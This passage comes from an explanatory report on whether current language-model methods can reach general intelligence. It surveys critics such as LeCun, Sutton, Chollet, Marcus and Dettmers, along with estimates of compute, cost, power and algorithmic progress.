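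Suppose a model has to predict the next frame of a video in which a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and its loss is the squared error of each pixel. If the ball makes a certain pixel white (1) half the time and leaves it black (0) otherwise, a guess of 0 or 1 has an average loss of 0.5, but a guess of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. The model therefore draws a grey smear in both places, which matches neither possible outcome. A language model avoids this problem by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability, but a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 256^196,608 possible versions, too many to list.

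Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one sharp future at random. LeCun still objects that they have to produce every detail, including the movement of leaves, which nobody could predict or needs to.

He also thinks text contains too little data. He puts a typical training set at 3 × 10^13 tokens, or about 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second, deliver 1.1 × 10^14 bytes. But the same number of bytes can hold different amounts of information. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so the child's data would compress far more than the text. Children born blind also learn to talk and reason, although they learn a good deal about the physical world through touch and hearing.

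LeCun asks why an AI that can win a mathematics olympiad can't clear a dinner table. This report's definition of general intelligence covers cognitive work, so that failure matters only for jobs that depend on the same physical understanding. These probably include engineering but not tax advice.

### How a JEPA works

LeCun's alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a summary of the next observation instead of the observation itself. One network, the encoder, turns each video frame into a short list of numbers z, called a representation. Another network, the predictor, takes the current z and an action and estimates the next z. In the simple version described by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, the loss is:

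loss = |predicted z − actual z|² + 0.1 × (how far the z's depart from a bell curve)

If a car drives past some trees, the encoder can omit the leaves from its representation, z, because including them would make the next z harder to predict.

With the first term alone, an encoder could make prediction perfect by giving the same list for every frame, a useless solution known as collapse. The second term prevents this by pushing the lists for different frames to spread out along every direction.

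A system with such a predictor can plan. It encodes the present view and a picture of the goal, then tries many random action sequences in the predictor. It keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, generates variations on them and repeats. After carrying out the first action or two, it looks again and makes a new plan.

LeCun uses the term "world model" for a system that predicts the consequences of actions. Some companies use it for programs that generate scenes a user can move around in, such as Google's Genie 3 or the Atlas model that World Labs announced on its *Research & Insights* page in 2026. LeCun says a world model should not be a video generator, and World Labs partly agrees. In a passage quoted by Transformer, the company wrote that without a deeper grasp of physics, systems like Genie 3 and one of its own earlier models show "what a viewer would see, not what is."

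### What JEPAs have achieved

The best-known demonstration comes from LeCun's time at Meta. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from about a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. The model controlled a robot arm in two laboratories that were new to it. It picked up a cup and put it down elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%.

In one of the laboratories, the team also tested Cosmos, a video-generating model adapted to the same robot. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for the JEPA, and never completed the pick-and-place task. This is evidence for LeCun's view, but it isn't conclusive. Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidate actions in each round as the JEPA, and the team knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. People also helped the JEPA by giving it pictures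 of two intermediate stages and moving the camera until they found a position that worked.

LeWorldModel has only 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. It beat two earlier JEPA methods at pushing a block and moving a jointed arm, but lost to both at the simplest task, finding a way between two rooms. It can also plan only a short way ahead.

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 and in early June had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its researchers have since criticised language models more directly. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a small JEPA on text alone, using pairs of texts that share only the scene they describe. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which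 also share the author's choice of words, so the model uses capacity on style.

They then measured how closely text models agree with an image model about which items are similar. For each item, they compared the ten nearest neighbours in each model. The JEPA, with 109 million parameters, shared an average of 1.8 of the ten with the image model, while a language model with 72 billion parameters shared 1.5. This is a large difference in efficiency, but agreement with an image model is much narrower than general ability, and a model that ignores wording can't write. To produce captions, Balestriero and LeCun had to connect image encoders to an ordinary language model.

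Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a JEPA can recover the hidden variables that generate its input data, such as the positions of objects. Within the class of worlds they studied, the guarantee holds only if those variables follow a bell curve, which many real quantities don't.

### Do errors pile up?

LeCun has another argument, which applies to text as well. At a New York University seminar in September 2025, reported by PPC Land, he declared that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". Autoregressive means that the model generates each token from those before it. If each step has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, the probability that n steps are all correct is:

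(1 − e)^n

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of error, a system has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error and a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% raises the chance of completing 10,000 steps to only 37%.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is right but assumes that errors are independent and the model can't recover from them. Both assumptions greatly affect the result. Suppose errors come in runs of ten, because one misunderstanding causes several. At the same average rate, about 90% of 1,000-step texts would then have no errors. Or suppose a model goes off course with probability 0.001 at each step and, once off course, recovers with probability 0.1 at each step. In the long run, it is on course 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001) = 99% of the time.

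*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) adds that most tokens are nearly certain and that errors happen mainly at a few key decisions, whose number grows more slowly than the text. If 1,000 tokens contain 20 such decisions and 10,000 contain 30, and each decision has a 1% risk of error, the chance of an error-free text falls only from 82% to 74%.

Dependence between errors can also make things worse. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each mistake that stays in the context makes later ones more likely, so the error rate grows exponentially. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a related weakness, in which models reliably correct an error when told that someone else made it but often miss the same error in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduces this blind spot by 89.3%,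 which suggests that the models can correct themselves but don't always do so.

The performance of reasoning models is strong evidence against the simple formula. If MAI-Thinking-1 used 20,000 tokens for each AIME answer and any error made the answer wrong, its score of 97% would require an error rate of about 1.5 per million tokens. It is much more likely that the model makes mistakes and corrects them.

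LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The argument also doesn't favour JEPAs, because they too feed their own predictions back in when they plan several steps ahead. *V-JEPA 2* reports that these predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, so the robot makes a new observation after every action. Coding agents that run tests after every change limit errors in the same way.

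### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton doesn't think language models are a good example of his Bitter Lesson. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that without a goal in the world, there is no way to judge whether what a model did was right. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as earlier general methods overtook programs built on human knowledge.

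Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already answers part of this, since it gives the model a goal and a result. But the model stops learning when its developers release it, whereas Sutton wants an agent that learns all its life. One of his main tools is temporal-difference learning, which he developed with Andrew Barto in the 1980s. The agent keeps an estimate V of how well things will go from each situation, called a value function, and corrects it after every step:

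new V = V + step size × (reward + V of the next situation − V)

Suppose an agent estimates its chance of closing a deal at 0.5, then at 0.7 after another meeting. With a step size of 0.1, it raises its estimate for situations like the earlier one to 0.52. It learns this from a single negotiation, before the deal closes, whereas GRPO would need many attempts from the same starting point.

Ordinary networks become worse at learning new tasks when they are trained for a long time. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of image-sorting tasks one after another. In an earlier version of the study, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a single-layer network. Resetting a very small share of the least useful units at each step preserved the ability to learn.

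David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, is pursuing the purest version of this view. Transformer reports that his company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build systems that learn without imitating human data. His precedent is AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. But AlphaZero could easily play millions of games, and the rules determined the result of each one. Few jobs offer either advantage, so an agent that starts without human knowledge may need far more experience than any employer could provide.

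### Chollet on searching for programs

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and he thinks networks are inefficient partly because of how they store skills. From the examples 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and 10 → 21, a person guesses the rule "double it and add 1", which works just as well for a million. A network fits a flexible curve to the examples, and usually needs many more of them to work even for numbers of a similar size.

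Chollet's alternative is program synthesis, in which the computer searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. But with 100 possible instructions, there are 10^20 ten-line programs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to try them all. In a June 2025 talk at a Y Combinator event, he proposed using neural networks to guide the search. If a network narrowed each line to three plausible instructions, only 59,049 programs would remain.

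This guidance has to be very accurate. If the right instruction makes the shortlist 90% of the time, all ten right instructions make their shortlists only 35% of the time. Otherwise, the search has to start again with longer lists. Chollet also wants the system to save useful pieces of program in a growing library, so that each solved problem makes the next one easier. He and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, in 2025 to build such a system.

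Chollet regards OpenAI's o3 as a real break from earlier models because it could adapt to unfamiliar puzzles while working on them, which pretraining alone had not made possible. Coding agents, which write a program, run it and revise it, now do something close to his guided search, but they lack the shared library unless someone gives them a place to keep one.

### Marcus on joining symbols to networks

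Marcus has made a similar argument since the 1990s. In an early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 0111, it produced 0110. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so gradient descent had adjusted the network to always produce 0 there. A rule with a variable, such as "output = x", works for any x, including odd numbers.

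Attention weakens this example, because an attention head can copy whatever value the matching token carries. Marcus claims more generally that networks remain unreliable outside the range of their training, and that a dependable system also needs explicit symbols, rules and records of individual things. In July 2025 he argued on his blog that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated this combination, known as neurosymbolic AI, because they do better when they can run ordinary code.

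That is a fair point, but tool use supports Marcus's view less than he suggests. It would support his view fully only if the symbolic part held the knowledge and did the reasoning, and in these models the network selects what to compute and interprets the result.

The start-up Unreasonable Labs is trying to give symbols the larger role. Its chief executive, Yuan Cao, compares a language model to a net that has holes however densely it is woven. According to the publication Transformer, an engineer asked the company's system to design a strong, flexible and light sheet, and it proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two of Transformer's journalists gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got something similar. They weren't experts, but their test shows how hard it is to prove that a language model couldn't have produced an idea.

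### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, so his doubts are harder to attribute to a long-standing dislike of the method. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Developers train models like the first student, often on tasks chosen to resemble the tests, and the high scores then don't carry over to ordinary work.

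Transformer quotes his conclusion that it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He later clarified that he expected scaling to keep improving models, but that something important would still be missing. He thought a system that learns as well as a person might be 5 to 20 years away.

Sutskever hasn't said what he would build. His main hint was that people have a much better value function than models do, partly in the form of emotions, which tell them early that a plan is going badly. This fits Sutton's view but is too vague to test. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly can be tested without knowing his remedy, and it contradicts Amodei's expectation that broad training will carry over to jobs the models weren't trained for.

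### Byrnes on the brain's algorithm

Byrnes is a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute. His two-part essay "Foom & Doom" (June 2025) predicts that language models will level off before reaching general intelligence and that a fairly simple learning algorithm, which nobody has yet found, will overtake them. He thinks the human brain already runs such an algorithm. People used it to invent farming, writing and physics with nobody to copy, whereas language models got most of their abilities by imitating people.

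In his account, the cortex and some related areas start with almost no knowledge of the world and build a model of it by predicting what comes next. Older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives, which act as rewards. The cortex generates a thought or plan, other circuits predict how rewarding it will be, and errors in both kinds of prediction keep changing the connections between neurons.

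Byrnes has also argued that a model can't learn to do this by imitation. When someone spends a year on a new branch of mathematics, their brain changes. To imitate that person's progress, a network with frozen parameters would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only what is in its context. Amodei is betting that a long enough context can reproduce that effect, or enough of it.

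Since Byrnes's essay, models trained with reinforcement learning have solved famous mathematical problems whose solutions nobody had written down. These results challenge his view, because imitation can't fully explain the models' abilities. He could reply that a proof is unusually easy to check, and that solving a known problem isn't the same as founding a new field. The larger weakness in his position is that nobody can yet write down his algorithm, so it has no results to compare with those of language models.

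### What the critics would keep

The critics differ mainly in how much of the learning method they would replace. None of their arguments is about tensor cores or number formats.

| Critic | Would keep | Would replace |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Networks, gradient descent | Token prediction as the training objective, and most reinforcement learning |
| Sutton | Networks, reinforcement learning | Imitation of human text, and frozen parameters |
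| Sutskever | Networks, large computers | The training method, in some way he hasn't disclosed |
| Chollet | Networks as guides | Weights as the main store of skills |
| Marcus | Networks for recognising patterns | Reasoning by networks alone |
| Byrnes | Learning by prediction and reward | The learning algorithm |

LeCun is the clearest example of a critic who rejects only the training objective. He tells researchers who want human-level AI not to work on language models, but the encoder and predictor in LeWorldModel are both transformers, and gradient descent trains them on a prediction task. By the rule used here, a JEPA is therefore an upgrade, and so is Sutton's agent if it learns by gradient descent. Chollet and Marcus reject more, because their proposed systems would use programs or symbols to do some of the reasoning outside the network. Byrnes's algorithm would count as a new principle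 unless it turned out to be a form of gradient descent, and Sutskever's can't be classified until he describes it.

### A survey of researchers

Most respondents to a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 shared these prominent critics' general conclusion. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The respondents had chosen to take part, and about two thirds were academics, so the figure may not represent the views of the people who build the largest models.

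The wording also allows people with different opinions to give the same answer. A researcher who expected one better form of attention to be enough could have answered "unlikely", and so could Byrnes. The result counts against the claim that scale alone is enough, but it doesn't show that three quarters of researchers want a different kind of learning system.

When the survey came out, reasoning models were about six months old. The mathematical results that helped persuade Patel came later and may have changed other minds too. The meaning of "current approaches" may also have changed, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning are now standard. But in 2026, Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind still reported a broad consensus that present methods would fall short, though they were summarising opinion, not polling it. A new survey would be more informative if it asked separately about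 larger models, familiar kinds of improvement and a new learning principle.

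## The view that chips, power and cost will set the limit first

Even if present methods could produce general intelligence, their developers might run out of better chips, electricity or money first. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued this in his December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen". He developed popular quantisation methods for running and fine-tuning language models in 4 bits. He does consider AI useful, and wrote a month later that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

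### Dettmers's case

Dettmers starts from the claim that computation is physical. A chip has to bring data to its arithmetic circuits, which takes longer when the data is further away. The level 1, 2 and 3 caches on a chip use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because much of their storage is further away. He writes that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a plain wire, since resistance and capacitance both increase with length. However, engineers can add amplifiers that make the delay roughly proportional to distance. Smaller transistors therefore reduce the resources needed for arithmetic more than those needed to move data.

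He adds that a designer could easily put 10 exaflops (10^19 operations per second) on one chip but couldn't supply it with data fast enough. With the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin, such a chip would have to perform about 520,000 operations on every byte it read to run at full speed. Rubin itself needs about 1,800 at its 4-bit speed, which is already a lot.

In his view, chips' performance for their cost stopped improving around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have added features that each give a one-time improvement, such as tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, and 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. (The date is a little late for some of these, since the V100 had tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory in 2017.) He expected improvements in how the chips in a rack work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

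Dettmers also argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. This is true of the scaling law, and he thinks it is true of research too, because most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones. He considers the transformer close to physically optimal and expects very little from further changes to attention. He argues that exponential improvement in chips used to offset the growth in resources needed, but that developers now have to pay for that growth themselves. He gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

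His definition of AGI includes physical work, and he thinks training data for that work is too expensive to collect. This report's definition of general intelligence covers only cognitive work, so his argument doesn't apply to it.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who worked on FlashAttention, replied a week later with "Yes, AGI Can Happen". Fu is a vice-president at Together AI, which sells efficient access to models and chips, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He argues, as summarised in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that existing chips could do far more than they do now. Chips often reach only about 20% of their peak speed in training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often stay below 10% when models are in use.

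Training runs could use their chips more efficiently, but the possible gain is limited. Raising utilisation from 20% to the 46% that Google reported for PaLM would give 2.3 times as much useful arithmetic. Frontier training compute has recently grown about 4.2 times a year, so that gain is equal to seven months of growth. Perfect utilisation would be equal to just over a year. Better utilisation is therefore another improvement that works only once. It has also come slowly, with Epoch AI finding a rise of about 10% a year among 22 models with estimates.

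The single-digit utilisation figures for models in use support Dettmers's argument at least as much as Fu's. Tensor cores are idle during generation mainly because memory can't supply data fast enough. Better software can help by serving more users at once, but it can't increase the speed at which memory delivers weights.

Fu counts 4-bit training as an improvement still to come, while Dettmers counts the 4-bit format as the last one available. Both could be right, because Nvidia has since used 4-bit training in a very large run, but the evidence for going below 4 bits is weak.

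They also disagreed about what the models of late 2025 showed. Dettmers thought Google's Gemini might signal a plateau. Fu answered that models lag behind hardware, since developers had trained the current models on older chips and had yet to make full use of clusters of more than 100,000 new chips. The evidence so far favours Fu, because Cotra and Denain found a faster fall in pretraining loss for 2026, although better methods may explain this as well as newer chips do. Dettmers allowed scaling two years, which end in December 2027.

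His claim about the transformer has held up less well. In 2026 DeepSeek-V4 cut the KV cache for a text of a million tokens to a tenth of its predecessor's, mostly by changing attention. This is a large gain on a problem that Dettmers himself called one of the most important in AI infrastructure. He also weakens his own argument by warning that small companies such as Moonshot are reaching the frontier with few resources, and that research could make giant data centres a liability. If research can do that, a hardware shortage is less of an obstacle to general intelligence.

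The two discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast, in an episode called *The End of GPU Scaling?* According to the episode's notes, Fu said agents were already good enough to help write GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on the chip. Such agents could recover some of the wasted speed he describes, but they wouldn't shorten the distance between memory and the arithmetic units.

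### Are chips still getting better?

Chips are still improving by most measures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical gain in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year. By its figures, OpenAI's data centres had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips and 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, or 0.5 H100s per kilowatt. Two years later they had the equivalent of 1.7 million and 1.9 gigawatts, or 0.9 per kilowatt, so performance per watt rose by about a third each year.

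Some of that gain may be the kind that Dettmers expects to end. At 16 bits, Nvidia's B200 performs 2.25 trillion operations per second for each watt. The later Blackwell Ultra performs about 1.8 trillion, and is more efficient only at 4 bits. As he would predict, memory has also grown from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% now, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

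But manufacturers are also easing the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Peak arithmetic speed can therefore understate how much more useful the hardware has become. These figures don't refute Dettmers, who expected rack-level gains to continue until about now.

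### Where the growth in compute comes from

Epoch AI divides the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three parts:

| Source | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |

Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6, less than the 4.2 measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of them. The shares are calculated from logarithms because the rates multiply. If chips stopped getting faster and the other trends continued, training compute would still grow about threefold a year.

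But training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. If they lengthened by 53% a year, they would go from three months to a year in just over three years, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a year as the practical maximum. After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power of the hardware used, which has risen about 2.4-fold a year. The world's stock of Nvidia chips has grown at nearly the same rate, 2.3-fold a year.

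A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the laboratory takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with 20% quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. Soon after that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's supply. Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

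### The bill over four years

The cost of the largest training run grows at the rate of compute growth divided by the improvement in computing power per dollar. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year and computing power per dollar improving by 30%, the cost rises 4.2/1.3 = 3.2-fold a year. The table starts from an illustrative round figure of $500 million for a run today.

| Assumption | Compute after four years | Bill after four years | Cost of the run |
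|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 300× | 106× | $53 billion |
| Chips stop improving | 300× | 300× | $150 billion |
| Runs stop getting longer (compute grows 2.4× a year) | 33× | 12× | $6 billion |

Past costs rose more slowly than the first row implies. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with the price of the chips spread over their working life. Four more years at that rate would multiply the cost by 33. This slower growth may partly reflect the gains from tensor cores and smaller formats. If so, costs would rise faster once those gains ended.

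These findings also contradict part of Dettmers's account of the past. He writes that developers used to get steady progress for roughly linear costs because better chips made up the difference. But at 2.4-fold growth a year, costs rise about 1,100-fold in eight years. Developers have been paying exponentially more all along, and it is unclear how much longer they can.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026. A $53 billion run would cost more than a year of all the company's computing at that pace. The largest technology companies could afford one, since their capital spending came to $156.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But after two more years on the same trend, a run would cost about $545 billion.

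Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches that conclusion from Anthropic's expansion, which has gone far beyond what its profits could pay for. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that, as of June, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to draw on savings or outside money.

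Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the leading laboratories can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling this spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect growth to stop suddenly, because even constant spending adds chips to the stock, and each year's chips are better than the last.

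### Power and local opposition

The power demand of the largest training runs has grown 2.2-fold a year and now exceeds 100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. It expects a single run to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, so the sites for such a run would cost about $150 billion to $600 billion, spread over the many runs they would host.

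Whether the electricity will be available depends on construction. Modern Power Systems reports a forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI that AI power capacity in the United States could grow from about 5 gigawatts to more than 50 by 2030. One training run at the upper end of the range would use almost a third of that capacity. Developers could spread a run across several sites, since data parallelism works even over slow links between them.

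People who live near the sites also have a say. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes homeowners who blame AI for their rising energy bills and city dwellers who worry about the climate. Water is another common complaint. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue after residents objected to its demand for water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits.

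As that example suggests, a single refusal tends to move or delay a data centre. A delay can still leave a company far behind. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, so if a company's biggest site opens a year late, the largest site's capacity could have more than tripled in the meantime. Refusals in many places at once would be more serious, because they would push developers towards sites with weaker grid connections or slower construction, and could slow the growth of computing capacity.

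### When less compute means less capability

A model's abilities depend on methods as well as training compute. Genewein and colleagues assume that better methods will keep cutting the compute needed for the same result to a third each year. If so, 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute means that effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year.

At that rate, a laboratory would take a year and a half to get the 49-fold increase that halves both penalties in the scaling law. If its training compute stopped growing but its methods kept improving threefold a year, progress would continue at less than half the speed, and the same increase would take three and a half years.

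This assumes that methods would improve just as fast without more compute, which is doubtful. Researchers need compute to find better methods, and small experiments can mislead them, as the trials of 4-bit training and Yandex's loss spike showed. With a fixed budget, every large experiment uses chips that could have trained the next model.

Some improvements help larger models more. For example, the gain from switching to Chinchilla's recipe, measured as a multiple of the compute each model used, was more than twice as large at the size of PaLM as at the size of GPT-2. Part of the past gain from better methods therefore came from applying them at growing scale, and that part would disappear if scale stopped growing. If Dettmers is right that ideas in a mature field mostly refine one another, the remaining gains would shrink too, and a limit on compute would then limit capability.

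Running models, rather than training them, could also set the limit. Epoch AI describes an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows only three- to fourfold. Chips that serve customers can't train the next model at the same time, and reinforcement learning also needs huge numbers of generated tokens. Even a model that could do nearly all skilled work might need so much computation per task that employers would use it only where its work was worth more than the cost of the chips' time.

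## What has driven capability growth, and whether it is slowing

A shortage of chips or money would be a serious obstacle to AI progress if past gains came mostly from larger training runs. It would matter less if they came mostly from better methods and data, because developers could go on improving their models with the chips they already have.

### Improvements measured in compute

To compare methods with scale, researchers ask how much extra compute an improvement is worth. If an old method reaches a certain loss with 4 × 10^20 FLOP and a new one needs only 10^20, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function f of the compute C:

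old method with compute C performs like new method with compute C / f(C)

When f is constant, the improvement reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. But f can also grow with C. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor E falls as C^−0.05 under the old method and as C^−0.10 under the new one. Then f grows as the square root of C, so a developer with 100 times the compute gets ten times the gain, most of which would not show up in an experiment on small models.

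### Halving every eight months

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models. They collected the log-perplexity, date and scale of 231 models from 2012 onwards, and used statistics to separate the effect of scale from improvement over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to compute efficiency growing 2^(12/8) = 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

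At that rate, methods improve 22,000-fold in a little under ten years, which is the total Gundlach's team uses for 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over the same period. In factors of ten, that is about 7 for compute and 4.3 for methods, so on a simple count compute accounts for 62% of the progress. Ho's team put the share of compute and data together at 60% to 95%.

This evidence all comes from models that other people built for their own purposes. The companies with the biggest budgets often had the best methods too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The analysis also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on such estimates calls this argument "potentially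 quite a devastating rebuttal". Estimates collected in the same post, made by various methods, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach's team at MIT took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer parts saved little compute. Rotary position encoding reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and newer schedules for the step size by less than 1.05.

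In the first version of the paper, the whole modern model had a gain of 6.3 over an LSTM, but multiplying the separate gains had predicted 16.7. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably do worse there than in a real Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each one contributed. Multiplying the gains of 1.2 or 1.3 that Microsoft AI and Moonshot reported for single changes would probably overstate their combined effect too.

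The revised paper measures a gain of 7.9 times. It then multiplies this by other people's estimates for improvements it did not test: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenisers. The result is about 76, still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

Scale explains most of the gap. In the first version, the gain over the LSTM rose from 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10^16, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about 2.6. The revised version extends the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget the team assumes for 2023:

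| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

With shares again calculated from logarithms, two changes account for 88% of the progress. The first version of the paper, which extended the trend to the larger budgets of 2025, gave 91%.

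These results contradict the opinion of Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind that steady progress came mostly from many small changes. Gundlach's team concludes that future progress may also depend on rare new architectures. That would not by itself support the sceptics, because a new architecture can still be an upgrade, as the transformer was. Their study ends in 2023, so it does not cover reasoning models or most of the recent work on attention.

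Its main weakness is the extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments ended below 10^17 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the scale in the table. The gain at 10^22 FLOP would be about 5,000 if it grew with scale as the first two measurements suggest, about 1,000 if it grew a quarter more slowly, and about 28,000 if it grew a quarter faster. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large transformers but have hardly tried with large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

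### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026) varied the training data experimentally in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which neither of the studies above did. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on the whole web, filtered by classifiers trained to identify pages that improve a model.

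Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on the data most like it. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better recipes had the effect of multiplying it by 3.7. Data and recipe hardly interacted, as the sum of their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

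The gains of 12.0 times from data and 3.7 times from models multiply to a total of 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Patel and Han describe the contribution of data as 3.24 times that of models, which is the ratio of the two gains. Measured logarithmically, as for Gundlach's results, data contributed about two thirds of the total gain.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Like Beren Millidge, they think its main contribution was to make large training runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure. At the Chinchilla ratio, that much compute trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Small models also benefit unusually from clean data, because they have less room than large models for low-value data.

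### Why the rates differ

The three studies look less contradictory in yearly terms:

| Study | Years | Compute (FLOP) | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (Ho's team) | 2012–2023 | All sizes | 22,000 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | 2012–2023 | 10^15 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 2019–2025 | 10^19 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
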